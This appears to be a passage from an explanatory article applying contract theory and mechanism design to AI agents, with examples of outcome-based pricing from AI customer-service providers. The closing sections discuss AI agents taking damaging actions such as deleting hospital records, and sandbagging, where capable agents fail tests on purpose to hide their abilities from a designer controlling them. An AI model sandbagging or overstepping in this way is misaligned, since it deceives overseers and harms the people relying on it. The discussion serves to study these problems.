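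Holmstrom and Milgrom concluded that weak incentives or a flat fee may be best in such cases, even if the principal can measure one of the tasks perfectly. She can also divide the work. For example, the hospital group could pay one provider per correction and pay another a flat fee to look for missing facts. But a flat fee brings back the incentive to run a cheap model, so the group has to decide which problem is worse.

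The robustness of linear contracts doesn't help here, because Carroll's guarantee applies only if the principal pays the agent a share of the reward she values. If she pays a share of a score instead, an action that raises only the score costs her money and brings her nothing.

Economists call a contract incomplete if it does not cover every situation that matters. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2019), Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield apply this idea to the goals people give AI systems, which also leave things out. Between people, shared norms fill many of the gaps. An employee who notices that a record mixes up two patients will usually tell someone, even if the contract doesn't mention it. As Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen summarise the argument, AI agents have no such built-in layer of common sense and values. Today's language models would often report the mix-up too, but because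 of their training, not how the customer pays.

### How providers charge in 2026

Customer service offers the clearest examples of payment by results. Intercom sells an AI agent called Fin that answers questions from other companies' customers. It charges $0.99 for each conversation Fin resolves, according to Sher's *Fin AI Agent outcomes*. A conversation counts as resolved if the customer confirms that the answer helped or leaves without asking for more help. Intercom therefore also charges when a frustrated customer gives up. It cancels the charge if the customer returns to the same conversation for more help, and charges nothing if Fin detects the frustration and passes the customer to a person.

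Salesforce charges $2 per resolution for its Help Agent, as Constellation Research's *Salesforce takes a run at outcome-based Help Agent pricing* reports. Salesforce promises not to charge if the customer asks for a person or "walks away unhappy". But under the formal definition, which Salesforce Ben obtained from the company, a conversation of at least two turns counts as resolved if the customer doesn't ask for a person and the final feedback is not explicitly negative. Salesforce would apparently still charge for a customer who leaves unhappy without saying so. Zendesk uses a language model to verify which conversations its agent has resolved, according to its *About automated resolutions for AI agents*.

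A price per resolution gives the provider a reason to use a better model. At $0.99, a model that resolves 70% of conversations instead of 60% brings in about 10 cents more per conversation, so the provider gains if the model adds less than that to the cost of each conversation. The incentive may still be too weak. If each resolution saves the customer's company $5, the improvement is worth 50 cents per conversation to the company, but the provider would turn down a model that cost 20 cents more. The provider can also earn more by making it harder to reach a person, which is the multitask problem again. The pricing terms create that incentive but are not evidence that any provider acts on it.

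Payment by results also moves risk to the provider. *Outcome Unit Gross Margin Is the Test of Outcome-Based AI Pricing* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026) reports that Intercom set its price at $0.99 per resolution when it expected each one to cost $1.21, and became profitable only later.

This kind of pricing is growing but still uncommon. In a survey of 830 software decision-makers in the first half of 2026, 18.7% of enterprises used it, according to Futurum Group's *Salesforce’s Agentforce Help Agent Bets on Pay-Per-Resolution, Will Enterprises Trust the Model?*. Rike and Buchanan cite a survey by the investment firm ICONIQ in which 23% of companies building AI products charged this way, up from 18% six months earlier. The Information's *OpenAI Starts Letting Some Customers Pay Only When the AI Works*, from late August 2026, reports that OpenAI has begun to let some major customers pay only when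 its AI completes a task. Salesforce still sells its other agents through credits, charges per conversation and user licences, according to its *Agentforce Pricing*.

### Who keeps the score

A principal who grades the work herself can save money by reporting good work as a failure. In the earlier example with a prize of 5b per pass, each false report saves her 5b. A provider that expects this has no reason to run the good model. In the customer service contracts, the provider largely counts the successes itself, which removes the principal's incentive to underreport them but gives the provider an incentive to overreport them. A test that neither party controls would avoid both problems.

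Companies can rely on courts and the wish for repeat business to hold each other to promised payments. A model can't sue over an unpaid bonus, so a promise to it is credible only if software delivers the reward automatically.

Future business can replace part of the payment. In the earlier example with success rates of 80% and 30%, the agent needs a prize of 0.5 to work on a single job. If the principal offers only 0.4 but will end the relationship after the first failure, Su's formula implies that the agent works if it values a payoff in the next round at least 0.42 times as much as the same payoff now. This threshold is too low because the formula leaves out the 20% chance that an agent fails, and loses the relationship, even when it works. Including these failures raises the threshold to 0.67. The principal also has to carry out her threat, even though continuing would earn her 0.48 a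 round.

### Agents with unknown aims and abilities

A linear contract can protect a principal who doesn't know everything the agent might do, but Carroll's guarantee assumes that the worst outcome is worth zero. An AI agent with access to a hospital's records could do worse than that by deleting them. In the worked example, the share with the best guarantee is 0.58, which leaves the agent 1.46 from its best known action. Suppose the agent also has a free action that brings in 7 half the time and causes damage of 20 otherwise. Under limited liability, the agent pays nothing towards the damage, so it earns about 2 on average from this action and takes it, while the principal loses about 8.5 on average. The principal therefore needs to restrict what the agent can do as well as pay it for results.

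*Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) combines rewards with such restrictions. The designer doesn't know the agent's preferences, which actions it can take or what information it has. But she knows every action that any agent might take and has beliefs about how likely each type of agent is, so she knows more than Carroll's principal. She also commits to her terms in advance.

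They prove that the designer can achieve anything possible with one round of tests or questions by instead asking the agent for its type and recommending what it should do. The terms must make answering honestly and following the recommendation better for the agent than lying, disobeying, or lying and then disobeying. They also state exactly when rewards can produce a given pattern of behaviour. A linear program can check this condition quickly, but finding the best pattern is harder.

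These rewards may be training signals that cost the designer nothing, so the results don't show how much she would have to pay an outside provider.

The theory depends on the fact that a capable agent can fail a test on purpose, which AI researchers call sandbagging, but a weak agent can't pass a test that is beyond it. In a simple model, Bergemann and colleagues study a designer who uses test results to decide which actions to allow each agent. If more capable agents have aims closer to hers, she does as well as if she knew each agent's aims and abilities. She can give capable agents more freedom, so they have a reason to show what they can do, and weaker agents can't imitate them. If more capable agents have aims further from hers, she would want to restrict them more, so they would hide their abilities. She then learns nothing useful from the tests and does best by allowing every agent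 the same set of actions.
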